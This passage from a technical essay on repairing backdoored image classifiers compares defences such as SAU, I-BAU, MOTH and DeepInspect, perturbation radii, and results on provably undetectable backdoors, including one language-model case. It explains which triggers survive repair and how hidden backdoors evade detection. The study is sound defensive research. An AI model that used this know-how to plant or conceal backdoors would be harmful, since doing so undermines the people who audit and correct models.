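| L-infinity, radius 0.1 | no | 0.80% |
| L2, radius 5 | no, but only just | 1.11% |
| L1, radius 300 | yes | 1.29% |

Whether the ball contained the patch made no visible difference, possibly because of how the search works. As printed, SAU's algorithm takes signed steps whatever the ball's shape, so from a zero start the first step changes every value by 0.2. Shrinking that step to fit the ball leaves a change of about 0.09 per value in the L2 ball and 0.1 in the L1 ball. All these searches would therefore begin with a faint pattern over the whole picture, even when the ball is large enough to contain a patch.

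A faint pattern might still trigger the planted behaviour. ResNets average their final features over all positions in the image. If a feature responds in proportion to the patch's contrast, wherever the patch is, then five copies at 20% contrast in different parts of the image have the same total effect as one copy at full contrast. The ball of radius 0.2 allows this, and a 32 × 32 image has room for 100 such copies. But if the feature responds only above some minimum contrast, copies below that minimum have no effect.

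Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers, which supports the idea that different patterns can have the same effect, although some of these triggers may work because of ordinary adversarial weaknesses.

*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely a pattern must match the trigger by searching for the largest alteration of a 6 × 6 patch that still produced the target label. On an ordinary backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the alteration had an L2 length of 7.76, as large as the limits on colour values allowed. Training models to respond more precisely to the original patch reduced this only to 6.68. An optimised patch of this size might also fool a clean model, so part of the tolerance may not come from the backdoor. The altered patches could also have high contrast, so the measurement does not show whether a faint pattern would work.

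Their repair experiments, which are more informative, used MOTH, a defence that reconstructs approximate triggers and trains the model against them. On CIFAR-10, MOTH left attack success rates of 1% to 34% for four ordinary backdoors and 88% to 99% for the more precise versions. Training on approximate triggers therefore seems to depend on the backdoor responding to them. The more precise backdoors were still not extremely precise, since the patch worked on 90.54% of images after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was added.

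This suggests that WaNet may also have survived on Tiny ImageNet because its training data include randomly warped images with correct labels, which train the model to ignore every warp except the attacker's. That precision cannot fully explain the result either, because the Input-Aware attack similarly trains a model to ignore triggers made for other images, and SAU cut that attack's ASR to 0.33% on the same dataset and network.

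Some of the defence's effect may come from ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. In SAU's ablation, the version whose perturbations probably had little influence on the model update still removed much of the patch backdoor but far less of the blended one, possibly because patch backdoors are easier to remove.

A direct test would start with a patch backdoor that faint perturbations do not activate. The tester would confirm that targeted searches in the ball of radius 0.2 succeed no more often than on a clean model, and that the features they produce do not resemble the real trigger's. If SAU still removed this backdoor, and did so better than clean fine-tuning, substitute triggers could not explain the removal. The case for substitute triggers would be much stronger if SAU failed on this backdoor but removed an otherwise identical one that does respond to faint patterns. Qiu and colleagues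 did not test SAU or I-BAU.

### What a larger radius costs

The defender would need a radius of about 0.35 to cover even the average WaNet warp on Tiny ImageNet. A perturbation can erase any contrast of up to twice the radius, as it does with faint triggers in poisoned data. A radius of 0.2 is therefore enough to make a horse with a brightness of 0.3 vanish into a background of 0.6, and a radius of 0.35 is enough to do the same to a horse of 0.1 on a background of 0.8.

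When the search erases a horse and leaves a grey picture, ordinary adversarial training still labels the picture "horse". It may label the same grey picture "deer" when the search erases a deer. No classifier can match both labels, so part of the worst-case loss isn't caused by backdoors or any other weakness of the model.

On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 0.2 reduced the clean accuracy of three backdoored models by an average of 9.5 points. SAU's more lenient update works better with a large radius. When Wei and colleagues doubled SAU's radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.2, average clean accuracy rose from 89.53% to 90.41% and recovered accuracy from 75.71% to 79.69%. They did not report results for a radius of 0.35. BackdoorBench says a larger limit "may not be good" but gives no figures.

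A shared perturbation avoids much of this conflict. If the defender adds the same δ to a horse and a deer, the difference between the two pictures stays the same:

$$(x_1+\delta)-(x_2+\delta)=x_1-x_2$$

A shared perturbation preserves the difference between the two pictures, except where clipping to valid colour values removes detail. Separate perturbations can make the pictures identical if the balls around them overlap. The standardised range above implies that CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Two unrelated images would then typically be about 19 apart in L2 distance, so the balls around them would overlap at I-BAU's radius of 10.

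Zeng and colleagues base their advice to choose a large L2 radius on tests with GTSRB, where clean accuracy usually rose after repair anyway. They found CIFAR-10 models much more sensitive to fine-tuning. The advice also may not apply to SAU, which perturbs each image differently.

### Other sets of perturbations

Instead of enlarging one ball, the defender can combine several smaller sets. The inner search then becomes

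$$\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\max_{x'\in S_k(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

where S_k(x) contains the versions of image x that the k-th kind of change can produce. S₁ might hold faint changes of up to 0.1, S₂ every possible 3 × 3 patch, and S₃ every warp that moves pixels by at most one position. This covers patches and warps without also allowing the perturbation to erase the horse. Wei and colleagues suggest such a combination as a remedy for large triggers.

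Training against the union takes more computation, because three searches of five steps add up to 15 steps per image, and the patch search must also choose among 900 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. A trigger that combines a warp with a faint pattern may still lie outside all three sets. The composite training of Gao and colleagues covers such combinations, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points. They trained from scratch, so a repair that starts from a finished model might lose less.

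Searching over warps alone takes fairly little compute. The defender can describe a smooth warp by the movement of a 4 × 4 grid of points, which takes 32 numbers, and compute gradients with respect to those numbers. But this search covers few other kinds of trigger, and the blended picture still largely worked as a trigger after the spatial training of Gao and colleagues.

A smooth pattern with changes below 0.2 is already in the L-infinity ball, but a pixel-by-pixel search may return something that looks like noise. If the defender searches over only the 64 lowest frequencies in each colour channel, they optimise 192 numbers instead of 3,072, and the result is always smooth. This might help with the low-frequency triggers that SAU sometimes left in place. It would be poor at finding patches, because their sharp edges need high frequencies.

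A defender can avoid specifying a shape by training a second network, a generator, to produce triggers that the repaired model learns to resist. DeepInspect, a defence from 2019, works roughly this way. In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it left ASRs of 48.50% for the patch, 52.62% for the blended picture and 61.82% for the smooth pattern, each more than three times as high as after I-BAU. It also took far longer, averaging 394 seconds. DeepInspect first has to decide which labels look suspicious, and some of its failures may come from that step rather than from the generator. But a generator covers only the triggers it learns to produce, and the defender has no simple way to tell which ones.

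If the defender perturbs hidden features, the trigger's shape in pixels doesn't matter, because a patch and a warp that cause the same change in a layer are equivalent from that layer on. In language models, training against such perturbations has removed backdoors whose triggers lie outside any small ball around the embeddings. But hidden features, like embeddings, have no fixed scale, so the radius is hard to choose. Suppose training doubles every feature in the perturbed layer and halves the weights applied to them. The model gives the same answers as before, backdoor included, but a perturbation of the same radius now has half the effect. Training can therefore lower the worst-case loss without removing the backdoor, unless the defender freezes the earlier layers or normalises the features.

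### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better perturbation sets cannot solve the problem in every case. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker who supplies a finished model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the result. In the first, inspecting the weights would reveal the backdoor, but querying the model would not. In the second, even inspecting the weights and the training data would not reveal it. The proof for the second form covers only very simple networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of random weights, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain statistical problem.

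The stronger form limits what a worst-case search can achieve. An efficient search cannot regularly produce more damage on backdoored models than on clean ones, because the amount of damage would then be a test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. A repair followed by a search is also an efficient algorithm, so the search results after the repair must look the same for both kinds of model, and the defender could not use them to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

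An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, because a defender can repair every model without first deciding which ones contain backdoors. If the repaired model gives the correct answer throughout the ball, no trigger in the ball can work, however well the attacker hid it. This is hard to establish, since failing to find a working trigger does not prove that none exists.

Eggen and colleagues extend the idea to two modern architectures, ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer. Any network that distinguishes two classes has directions in its internal features that separate them. Their attack strengthens one of these directions instead of adding foreign structure. They argue that detecting the change amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture, without proving it, that this is intractable in practice. An earlier preprint offers a proof for pre-trained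 image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues object that it compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights already contain added random noise.

None of the five defences tested against their backdoors, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. I-BAU and SAU were not among the five. If the attack relies on directions that every classifier needs, a search through hidden features would find similar directions in clean models, and erasing them would damage ordinary classification. Eggen and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean copy of the model. A defender who had one could compare the output-layer weights, which are the only ones the attack changes.
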